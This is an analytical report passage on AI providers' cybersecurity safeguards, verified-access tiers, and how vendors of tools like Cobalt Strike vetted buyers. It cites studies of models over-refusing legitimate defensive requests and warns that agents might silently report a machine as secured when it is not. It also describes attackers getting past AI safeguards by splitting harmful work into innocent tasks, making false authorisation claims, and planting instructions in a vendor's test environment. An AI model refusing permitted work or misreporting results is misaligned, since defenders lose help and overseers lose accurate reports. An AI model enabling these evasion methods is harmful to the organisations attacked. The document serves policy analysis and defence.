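Users can also claim good intentions they don't have, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they said they were doing defensive testing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that some models refused more often when users made such claims, even when the claims were true. The Scale AI study examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation, for instance by saying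 they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests.

Students might have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain some of that difference. The researchers therefore rewrote the requests without the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them. That association is understandable after GTG-1002, but it meant that the models refused defenders more often when they truthfully said they were authorised.

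Campbell and colleagues conclude that safeguards should analyse the user's intent, using more of the conversation. Linder and colleagues argue in effect that intent cannot be reliably inferred from a request, so providers should decide based on its content. But Campbell and colleagues agree that users' own statements are a poor guide to intent, and Linder and colleagues are open to giving verified users more freedom. The two groups still disagree about whether a provider can infer intent from a conversation well enough to act on it. Because an attacker can keep up a false story throughout a conversation, evidence from outside it, such as a verified employer, should count for more.

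A sensible rule would let a stated purpose count against a user but never in their favour. A user gains nothing by falsely confessing to malicious intent, but an attacker can easily lie about having permission. Anthropic's ban on requests with stated malicious intent follows the first half of this rule. Anthropic also wrote in July that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Since a user's claim can't establish those facts, a provider has to check customers before the request arrives.

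On 7 May 2026, OpenAI published a comparison showing how customer verification changes GPT-5.5's response to a request for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw. The default model either stopped with a security warning or declined and offered defensive help, such as a tool to check for affected software. For a customer verified through Trusted Access for Cyber, the same model wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

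OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the verified customer, and offered to help check systems that the customer owned. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and reported breaking into a test service. The request did not mention permission, so OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the account. Verifying a customer's identity does not show that a particular web address belongs to them or to a client. OpenAI's written policy makes customers responsible for this. As of 30 November 2026, it forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond what the authorisation covers.

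Removing a filter may also do little if the provider has trained the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that removing the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol for customers on Daybreak Blue, the lower of two levels of verified access, raised the share of advanced security requests the model completed only from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95%. A provider that decides to allow a category of work therefore has to check that its model will do it.

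### What over-refusal costs defenders

Over-refusal means declining legitimate work. In the student competition, the three models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused 291 of the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rates were highest for some of the most useful defensive tasks:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
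| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other requests. In a statistical test, the overall meaning of a request predicted refusal far better than the presence of such words. This suggests that the models refused requests that resembled harmful ones, rather than simply matching keywords. That is a problem for defenders, whose job requires them to ask about attacks.

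These percentages are a poor guide to current models, since all three date from 2024. The researchers also counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, and identified refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases. But the problem persists. In June 2026, SC Media reported that security researchers, including the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, were finding that Fable 5 blocked harmless work. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its filters could block legitimate defensive work.

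Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this extra zone a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier that helped bring Fable 5 back after the export controls also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

Refusing extra requests as a safety margin blocks many honest ones because attackers are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that stops 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block about 100 honest requests for every malicious one it stopped. The real proportions are probably different, but a provider with millions of honest customers will face a similar problem even with a very accurate filter.

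Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's security filters than from Fable 5's earlier filters. Part of that reduction came from allowing everyone to look for vulnerabilities, so the figure does not measure how much better the filters became at telling good requests from bad. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable, and its filters were still more likely to block a request than those of Opus 5, another Claude model.

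Safeguards most clearly hinder defenders who need exploits to prove that a flaw matters. In OpenAI's tests of defensive tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards for unverified users, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access level for verified users. For red-team work, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. But verification was not always enough. By 30 November, Daybreak Blue customers got the more permissive treatment on Astra only if OpenAI had also approved their organisation for the higher level, Daybreak Red.

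Verification also helps customers whose legitimate work a filter blocks by mistake. In July, Anthropic listed incident response and studying malware as benign, yet its October programme includes both among the uses for its lowest verified tier. Anthropic warns that even approved customers may have allowed work blocked.

A provider can reduce the harm done by a refusal by offering partial help. Fable passes blocked security requests to a weaker model, so the customer still gets some help. GPT-5.5 offered to check for affected software, which is part of the defensive job, without supplying an exploit. A product like Claude Security can give the customer only the finished result, which Anthropic says is much safer because the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can steer the model.

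Alternatives like these are especially useful when the defender is an automated agent. A person who is refused can rephrase the question or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might instead fail silently and report a machine as secured when it is still exposed. This is plausible, but their study tested only single questions. It counted refusals and did not measure whether any of them made a break-in worse.

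Providers should also not treat a block as proof of wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. When a provider sets a large safety margin, most of the people it blocks may have done nothing wrong.

### When a harmful task arrives in pieces

A filter could rate every request correctly and still miss a campaign like GTG-1002's, which reached Claude as small, separate jobs. Each job might correctly be rated "minimal contribution", but the harm came from the combination, which nobody reviewing a single job could see.

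A stricter filter would not be a good solution, because stopping an attack made of ordinary jobs would mean refusing those jobs, including the code scans that Linder and colleagues' experts rated as quite common among defenders. The researchers acknowledge this limit of their framework and call judging individual requests necessary but not sufficient.

OpenAI's list of threats for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across several conversations, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI therefore tries to assess whole operations as well as individual messages, which requires monitoring accounts over time. Even then, no single provider sees the whole plan if an attacker uses several companies' models. If OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, it can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use work normally allowed to the public. This lets a provider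 respond to a worrying pattern without restricting everyone, but a defender whose account it misjudges loses help that other customers still get.

Filtering individual requests still makes attacks harder. An attacker who has to divide up a task must know which pieces are needed, make each one look innocent and put the results together. Many novices, who would otherwise gain the most from a capable model, could not do this. Filtering is less of an obstacle to an organised group like GTG-1002, which could reuse its software for dividing up tasks against one target after another.

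## Verifying customers and setting access tiers

A request by itself rarely shows whether the sender has permission, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a programme in which customers who prove who they are and what work they do face fewer blocks on security requests. Banks call this kind of customer verification know-your-customer checks, or KYC. It can show that a real person or company is behind an account and that they plausibly do security work. It also gives the provider someone to hold responsible.

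The programmes are new, and their rules change within weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started with automated identity checks in February 2026, then added tiers for customers willing to prove more about their work. OpenAI introduced its present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Google announced its Fairwind Program on 2 September, and *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited programme for governments and trusted partners. Anthropic replaced a single level of verified access with three tiers on 6 October. In early October, Anthropic aimed to decide every application within seven business days and was not yet reviewing products that customers wanted to build for their own clients. By 2 December, it had set separate targets for the two lower tiers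 and had begun accepting applications for some products.

### What each tier allows

These were Anthropic's terms on 2 December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, responding to break-ins, studying malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating real attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
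| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of offensive security work | Proof of authority to test such systems, plus a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
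| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews were running late | None |

All three tiers include the same models, up to Mythos 5.2. A customer's tier determines how Anthropic adjusts its security safeguards but doesn't affect safeguards in other fields, such as biology. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application.

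Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. Under the early October terms, Anthropic makes an exception for members of Project Glasswing, who move into Specialized Access for current models without a new approval, even though it originally picked many of them because their software is widely used.

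OpenAI similarly separates defensive work from offensive work. As of late November 2026, it offered Daybreak Blue for work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red for penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits. It required separate approval for its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, so in practice it had three levels too. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released that model on 5 November to a small number of approved customers.

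Google has a single programme for organisations, called Fairwind. It allows dual-use work such as authorised attack simulations, but only for defence and academic research. On 1 October, Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model to Fairwind members first, without the usual guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Identity and organisation

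An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account submits its single application, and should use an email address at the organisation's domain. If the organisation buys Claude through a cloud company, the applicant also runs a command in the cloud account to prove that they administer it.

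OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that an organisation first fills in a form, then completes a business check run by Persona, an outside identity-verification company. OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation is suitable. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google runs background checks on organisations to verify their security history and review their record of ethical operations. Applicants have to go through their Google Cloud account team, so an organisation must first become a Cloud customer.

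Verifying a customer's identity makes dishonesty riskier for them, though it doesn't show that they are honest. A person with one passport can't easily come back under another name after a ban, and police can find them. A company also has money and a reputation to lose. Under the terms OpenAI used in August 2026, organisations guaranteed that their application was accurate and promised to report any changes. They also agreed to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on their liability, if a third party sued over a use of their access that breached the terms. Those terms give a bank or a software maker a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they would hardly deter a criminal who had set up a shell company to get access.

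### Evidence of security work

For Defense Access, Anthropic asks applicants only to describe what they do and how they will use Claude. For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on who is applying:

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| A company's own red team | Proof of a company security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year; the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and either staff certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
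| A government red team | The same, without the proof of a security programme |
| A penetration testing firm | One of: a recent credit for finding a flaw, authority to issue official flaw numbers, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a testing accreditation |
| A smaller firm with none of those | All of: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |

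In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. The "credit" in the third row means being named as the finder of a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic wants evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's. These rules are sensible because a forger controls their own website but not a registry run by someone else.

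However, an established firm can meet the evidence requirement with a single recent CVE credit, while a firm without one has to produce four kinds of documents. Anthropic says that meeting a row of the list does not guarantee approval, so its reviewers can presumably look harder at an application that seems thin. A CVE credit is good evidence of skill, but much weaker evidence of what the firm does with the flaws it doesn't report.

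### Account security

Once a provider has checked a customer's identity and approved them, it sees only the account, and anyone who takes over the account gets its permissions. All three providers therefore set conditions on how customers log in.

Multi-factor authentication means proving identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. A fake login page can collect both. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, respond only to the genuine site, so a fake page gets nothing usable. API keys, the secret strings that let software use a model on a customer's account, are a weaker point because anyone who copies one can use the model on that account too.

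For Defense Access, Anthropic asks organisations to confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which puts every employee's login under central control, and malware protection on managed devices.

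OpenAI is stricter with individuals than Anthropic. Since 1 October 2026, a person with Daybreak Blue must have a physical security key, and a passkey stored on a phone does not count. Organisations follow a separate process, and those with Daybreak Red must enforce single sign-on. By default, OpenAI accepts software requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copied an API key would also have to get inside the customer's network to use it.

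### Limits on use and work for clients

The user limits in Anthropic's two upper tiers restrict the most dangerous help to a team that the provider has some chance of knowing. A customer can add only people on the team named in its application, and administrators count towards the limit. If a customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access is looser, because on Anthropic's Team plan for small organisations it applies to every user, including those outside the security staff.

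OpenAI leaves its reduced safeguards off by default, even for approved customers. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user signed in with ChatGPT also has to switch them on before making a request. This limits what an intruder can get from an ordinary employee's account. Google requires Fairwind members to give access only to internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and to track who uses it.

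None of Anthropic's tiers covers work for clients by itself. A firm needs a second approval for each service or product, which takes about a week, and Anthropic can remove firms that start without it. In December it was accepting applications for two arrangements:

- **Managed service.** The firm's staff use Claude for a client, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- **Constrained product.** Clients use a defensive tool built on Claude, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. The firm needs Defense Access and must let Anthropic retain the data.

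Anthropic was not yet accepting products that let a firm's clients give the model their own instructions. Anthropic has verified only the firm, so such products would give its unverified clients the same access as a verified customer.

The rule is awkward for penetration testers, who almost always work for clients. Red Team Access lets them build their tools and test their own systems, but they need the managed service approval before they can use Claude on a client's network. OpenAI goes further and bars Daybreak customers from using their access for security services they sell. Firms that serve clients must use the separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI expanded in August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the programme as a way to reach organisations through the security companies they already use.

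No provider's published terms include a check that a particular target has agreed to a test. Anthropic has red teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test, but like OpenAI, it relies on the customer's word. A provider could require proof that a server's owner has agreed to the test, much as Anthropic already has cloud customers prove they control an account by running a command in it. That would be a nuisance for a red team testing thousands of machines, so it probably suits only the most dangerous work.

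### Review and withdrawal

An organisation's staff and business change after it applies, so a provider needs a way to withdraw approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for such activity. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund and can ask a customer for more documents at any time.

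OpenAI also withdraws access for security lapses. Under guidance OpenAI published in November, an individual who turns off the required account protection, or no longer has a qualifying security key registered, can lose access to Daybreak Blue. To regain it, the person must fix the problem, verify their identity again and wait for another review.

Withdrawing access quickly limits the damage from a hijacked account, but it could also leave an innocent hospital without its tools during a break-in. A provider with the power to narrow access, as Anthropic has, could instead stop an account it suspects from writing exploits while still letting it study malware and read logs.

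### How good a check has to be

A provider can set out the decision to admit someone as a comparison. Let p be the chance that an applicant is honest, B the benefit of giving an honest applicant access, and H the added harm a dishonest applicant would do with it. Access is worth granting if

pB > (1 − p)H,

which is the same as p > H / (B + H).

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that B is 1 and H is 50, so that one attacker does as much harm as fifty defenders do good. Then p must exceed 50/51, or 98.0%. If 95% of applicants are honest, the provider can't simply admit everyone. Now suppose it introduces a check that passes 90% of honest applicants. For every 1,000 people who apply, the results are:

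| Check | Honest people admitted | Dishonest people admitted | p among those admitted | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 95.0% | −1,550 |
| Passes 10% of the dishonest | 855 | 5 | 99.4% | +605 |
| Passes half of the dishonest | 855 | 25 | 97.2% | −395 |

The programme does more harm than good if its check stops only half of the dishonest applicants, even though 97.2% of the people it admits are honest. With these numbers, the check has to stop about two-thirds of the dishonest applicants for the good to equal the harm.

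The example also shows why a provider would want tiers. If the help were less dangerous, with an H of 10, p would need to exceed only 90.9%, and the provider could admit everyone without a check. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to ask Defense Access applicants for much less evidence than red teams. H includes only *added* harm, so it falls when attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model or when the provider is good at catching misuse after admission.

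The weakest assumption is that all dishonest applicants would do equal harm. The people best able to fool a check would probably also do the most damage. If the five who got past the better check each did more than 171 units of harm instead of 50, the programme would again do more harm than good.

A provider also can't observe how many dishonest applicants it admits, because it learns only about those it later catches. It could get a rough estimate by hiring people to apply under false pretences and counting how many are admitted.

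### How impostors can get through

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work in combination with its other safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows several ways such checks can fail. Anthropic does not say that any of the attackers below passed its own verification, but their methods and backgrounds are relevant to each of the steps above.

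GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking group that broke into hotel booking and financial technology companies for money. It sent victims to fake identity-verification pages that relayed their actions to the real service, so the victims completed a genuine check with genuine documents. The group captured the documents and the verified session, then used that session from its own machines.

A live selfie does not prevent this, because the right person is in front of the camera. Phishing-resistant login helps more, because a security key would not respond to the imitation site, so the group could not use that site to take over an account the key protects. OpenAI is therefore right to require individuals to register a key before they verify their identity. But the key would not help if an attacker opened the account, registered their own key, and tricked somebody else into supplying the face and passport.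 To catch that, a provider would need to compare the person who passed the check with whoever uses the account afterwards.

GTG-50020 also used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through automated identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later. A provider should therefore hesitate to treat an old, verified and quiet account as proof that its holder is trustworthy. The group's stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic reports that other groups have looked for ways to get access to restricted models through trusted access programmes.

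Genuine evidence of security work can still mislead. Anthropic investigated several criminals whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One claimed to have received legitimate bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. This person also appeared to use bug-bounty reports to research targets.

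Anthropic is repeating a criminal's claim, which may be exaggerated. But the claim is plausible, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder reports it, exploits it or does both. Anthropic designed Defense Access for bug bounty hunters, among others, and they can submit their public profiles as evidence. A reviewer who saw those two payments would have learned that the applicant was competent and that two companies had been satisfied with a report. A provider should count such a record as evidence of skill, but it needs other evidence to judge whether an applicant is honest.

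The case of GTG-10007 shows that a background in the security industry has the same weakness. Anthropic describes the group as Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan. Two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another, QiAnXin.

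The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. At the same time, it ran a vulnerability-research programme that would have looked legitimate at a university. Claude examined a major security product for flaws, and the operators confirmed several previously unknown ones on their own test machines. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. The group also tried to exploit this equipment on several governments' networks.

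These operators could have described their studies, work experience and research truthfully in an application. Under Anthropic's current rules, they could have applied as individuals only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover writing exploits. To apply as a team, they would have needed a registered organisation. But people who find that many flaws could earn a CVE credit, which is one of the items a testing firm can use to qualify for Red Team Access. That credit is also becoming a weaker signal of expertise as models make flaws easier to find.

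Applicants' country and employer might have counted against them. In early October, Anthropic said it considered the legal environment an organisation operates in, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules would exclude some groups like GTG-10007, but they would also exclude some honest researchers because of where they live.

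### Who the paperwork keeps out

Every extra document a provider requires stops some defenders as well as some attackers. In the illustrative example, suppose heavier paperwork cut the share of honest applicants who got through from 90% to 50%. The check would still stop nine attackers in ten, and 99% of the people admitted would be honest, but the programme's net benefit would fall from 605 to 225. A provider that measured only the share of its customers who are honest would not notice this loss.

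Access tiers restrict independent researchers the most. They can get Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, but not its tier for developing exploits. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, which doesn't reduce refusals on its Astra models. Google's programme is for organisations. Yet these researchers find and report serious flaws in other people's software, often without a client or an employer to vouch for them.

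There is a reasonable case for treating individuals differently from organisations. An organisation has staff who might notice a colleague's misuse, controls on its devices and assets that a court could seize, while an individual may have none of these. But that argument supports closer supervision of individuals more than it supports a ban. A provider could offer individuals who have proven themselves some help writing exploits on an isolated test system that it runs, where they could demonstrate a flaw but could not reach anybody's live network.

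Small firms are in a slightly better position because Anthropic has a route for them. But a firm with only one certified tester, or one that opened nine months ago, does not qualify. Such a firm would need one of the credentials that larger firms use, such as a CVE credit in its own name, and a new company may not have had time to earn one. Money is also an obstacle. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access, but does not guarantee funding or approval.

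Some applicants abroad may be unable to apply at all, because as of November OpenAI did not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic gives three testing accreditations as examples, including CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP, an American one. A good firm in Nairobi or Jakarta may hold neither, though it could still use an internationally recognised certificate or a CVE credit. Its application for Specialized Access would also depend on a review that involves a foreign government.

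Rejected applicants may never learn why they were turned down. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, concerns an applicant whom OpenAI rejected after a successful identity check. OpenAI's support staff replied there that they could not override or explain the result, or offer a retry or an appeal. By November, OpenAI allowed a second attempt in some cases, but support staff still could not overturn or explain a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

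A provider has some reason to keep its verification methods secret, since a detailed explanation would help impostors improve their next application. It should still offer an appeal, because staff can review a case again without telling the applicant how the check works. Providers also make mistakes. In November, OpenAI said it had corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and said the fault was its own, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

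### Whether the customer can use the access safely

Critics of these programmes object that admission by an AI vendor does not make the customer's own controls adequate, and that a board or an insurer might wrongly treat it as proof that they are. The objection is sound, because a provider's review mostly checks whether the customer is genuine and means well. A genuine customer can still be careless, and the review gives little indication of what will happen when an engineer gives the model a password and leaves it running overnight.

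Much of what a provider knows about those controls comes from the customer. Anthropic asks organisations to attest, in a signed statement, to their background checks, device management and network restrictions. Attackers have found gaps at companies that AI providers do business with. In one intrusion, GTG-50020 obtained an AI vendor's working API keys for several providers' models by planting instructions in the vendor's automated test environment.

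The model itself can also pose a risk to honest customers. When OpenAI launched its August tiers, it warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of both misuse and misalignment, in which the model acts against its users' intentions. It advised customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, to specify which targets the model may touch, and to monitor what it does. These precautions are only advice, and a customer admitted to Daybreak can ignore them.

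A provider can use software to check some conditions of access instead of taking the customer's word for them. Anthropic's developer console keeps a workspace's special access inactive until its settings meet the requirements for the tier, including the limits on API keys. For controls that software can't check, such as background checks on staff, a provider could ask for an independent audit before it grants the highest tiers. Audits would add paperwork, but mainly for large organisations seeking the most dangerous help, and these are best able to handle it.

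## What sellers of attack tools, exploits and spyware learned about vetting buyers

Sellers of attack tools, exploits and spyware had to decide whom to trust with dangerous software long before AI providers did, and many said they chose their customers carefully. Lawsuits, police operations and leaked files have since revealed much about who ended up with their products. The AI providers' programmes are too new to have faced a comparable test.

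An attack tool vendor sells a program that testers use to imitate an intruder. An exploit broker sells a way into a specific product, such as a phone's operating system. A spyware company sells a complete system, usually to governments, for secretly taking over phones or computers and copying their contents.

### How Cobalt Strike's makers chose their customers

Red teams use Cobalt Strike after they have gained access to a client's network. The operator installs a small program called Beacon on one machine, then uses it to explore that machine, copy files and bring in more software. The exercise tests whether the client's security staff would notice a skilled intruder, so the tool has to behave like real malware. Fortra, the American company that owns Cobalt Strike, writes in its compliance statement that the product "aspires to differ little" from the malware it imitates.

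A Cobalt Strike licence starts at $3,540 per user per year, according to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*. Fortra assesses the risk of every order and trial request, considering where the user is and whether they plausibly need the tool. It checks foreign buyers against American sanctions lists and has some customers sign a statement on permitted uses. Fortra also makes the trial version worse at evading defences. Licensed copies put a customer number into the attack files they generate, so an investigator who recovers one has a lead to the licence.

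In an undated post, Strategic Cyber LLC, the company that originally sold Cobalt Strike, described a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from a genuine police email address. The company did not doubt the organisation's identity or location, but it refused because it could not see why a small police department would need Cobalt Strike. A few days later, an oddly written reply came from the same address, under the name of a Minolta copier. The company concluded that someone had broken into the department's systems, and it phoned to warn the department. It would have let this attacker through if it had checked only the buyer's identity and not its need for the tool.

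MDSec's *Nighthawk* describes stricter rules for a rival British tool of that name. MDSec asks who ultimately owns each buyer, because it expects criminals to set up shell companies. It sells at least three licences at a time, which rules out individuals and one-person firms, and it refuses buyers outside the countries its existing British export licences cover. It doesn't let prospective customers install trial copies, but the few who insist on a hands-on test can use the software in a lab that MDSec runs. Each finished copy carries hidden marks that identify the buyer.

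When MDSec published these rules, it had turned away many more buyers than it had accepted and had seen no abuse of Nighthawk. But its three-licence minimum also excluded honest testers, and critics on social media attacked it for that. Independent researchers have a similar complaint about the AI providers' highest access tiers.

### How criminals got the tools anyway

Conti, a ransomware gang with 65 to more than 100 members, paid a legitimate company to secretly buy Cobalt Strike on its behalf. Krebs on Security (2022), a cybercrime news site, studied almost two years of the gang's leaked chats and found that Conti had spent $60,000 and several months getting a valid licence. About half of the money apparently paid for the licence, and the rest went to the company.

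Vetting therefore roughly doubled Conti's price and slowed the gang down. This might have stopped a teenager, but the extra $30,000 was about one six-thousandth of the at least $180 million that the gang made in 2021. The seller might have found nothing wrong even if it had checked the buyer's registration or ownership more closely, because the buyer was a real business. The seller would have had to notice that the business didn't need the tool, or that somebody else was using it.

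Some attackers turned to Brute Ratel, a newer red-team tool, as security products got better at spotting Cobalt Strike. Thomas, in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*, relays reports that attackers created sham American firms to pass the checks for buying a licence. The tool's developer, Chetan Nayak, could revoke a licence when he learned of abuse. But in September 2022, somebody uploaded a valid copy to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. A Russian-speaking group obtained the copy and removed the software's licence check, so revoking a licence could not disable the cracked version, which spread across criminal forums.

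The same had already happened to Cobalt Strike. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) says that criminals had been downloading pirated copies since the mid-2010s. In November 2020, according to Thomas, source code for version 4.0 appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Criminals also had the guides and training videos that came with the legal product, so they needed little money or skill to use the software.

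Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. The figure counts attacks by those ransomware families, so some may not have involved cracked copies. Microsoft also saw hackers working in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use the copies.

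A seller of downloadable software has to be right about every customer, since one leaked copy can supply everyone else. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking the program. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so a leak is more likely than not.

### Recovering control of Cobalt Strike

Fortra could not recall the cracked copies of its software, so it tried to remove them. On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share warnings, to disrupt the servers that criminals ran with those copies. The three organisations could then notify internet companies and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline.

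The plaintiffs did not have to know the criminals' names before suing. SecurityWeek reports that the lawsuit was against 16 unidentified people, including members of the Conti, LockBit and BlackCat ransomware groups. Part of the case was about copyright, because the criminals had altered and misused code belonging to Microsoft and Fortra.

Police followed with an operation in the last week of June 2024. The NCA and its partners targeted 690 addresses hosting copies of Cobalt Strike, spread across 129 internet companies in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. Police took down some servers themselves, and for others, they and private companies notified the hosting companies. The investigation had taken more than two and a half years.

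In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. The partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. On average, they took down a newly detected copy within a week in the United States and within two weeks elsewhere.

Outside figures are less encouraging. In its *2025 Year in Review*, Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, reported that Cobalt Strike accounted for about half of the control servers it detected for tools of this kind in 2025, down from about two-thirds the year before. In its full report, Recorded Future (2026) attributes the drop partly to slightly fewer Cobalt Strike detections and partly to its own decision to track more tools.

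Both accounts could be true. Fortra counts unauthorised copies, while Recorded Future counts servers used by both criminals and legitimate red teams. Fortra's figure also covers the two years to early 2025, so much of the fall may have come before the period in which Recorded Future saw only a slight one. But Fortra has an interest in reporting a large fall and did not explain its method when it announced the 80% figure, so it is safer to conclude only that abuse fell.

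Some attackers may also have switched tools. In a year, the share of detected servers running RedGuard rose from about 2% to 5%, and the share running Supershell rose from under 0.5% to over 2%. Better detection could account for some of that growth, but taking down one product would not remove the demand for such products.

Keeping the legitimate product up to date helped a little. Bitdefender reports that when Google tried to help defenders detect misuse of Cobalt Strike, it focused on older versions because paying customers were more likely to have the latest one. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains that, from version 4.9, a licence file works with only one release. A thief therefore cannot use an old licence file to run a new version.

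### Metasploit and the case for openness

Metasploit's makers took the opposite approach and let anyone download, read and change their collection of exploits and testing tools for free. The security company Rapid7 maintains Metasploit and sells a version with more automation and support.

Supporters of open attack tools argue that skilled criminals will write or steal their own, so restricting such tools mostly hurts defenders. A school or small hospital that can't afford a red team can use Metasploit to check whether a known flaw affects its machines. Students can learn from it, and makers of security products can study its code and write rules to detect it. A public exploit also pressures a software maker that has been slow to fix a flaw.

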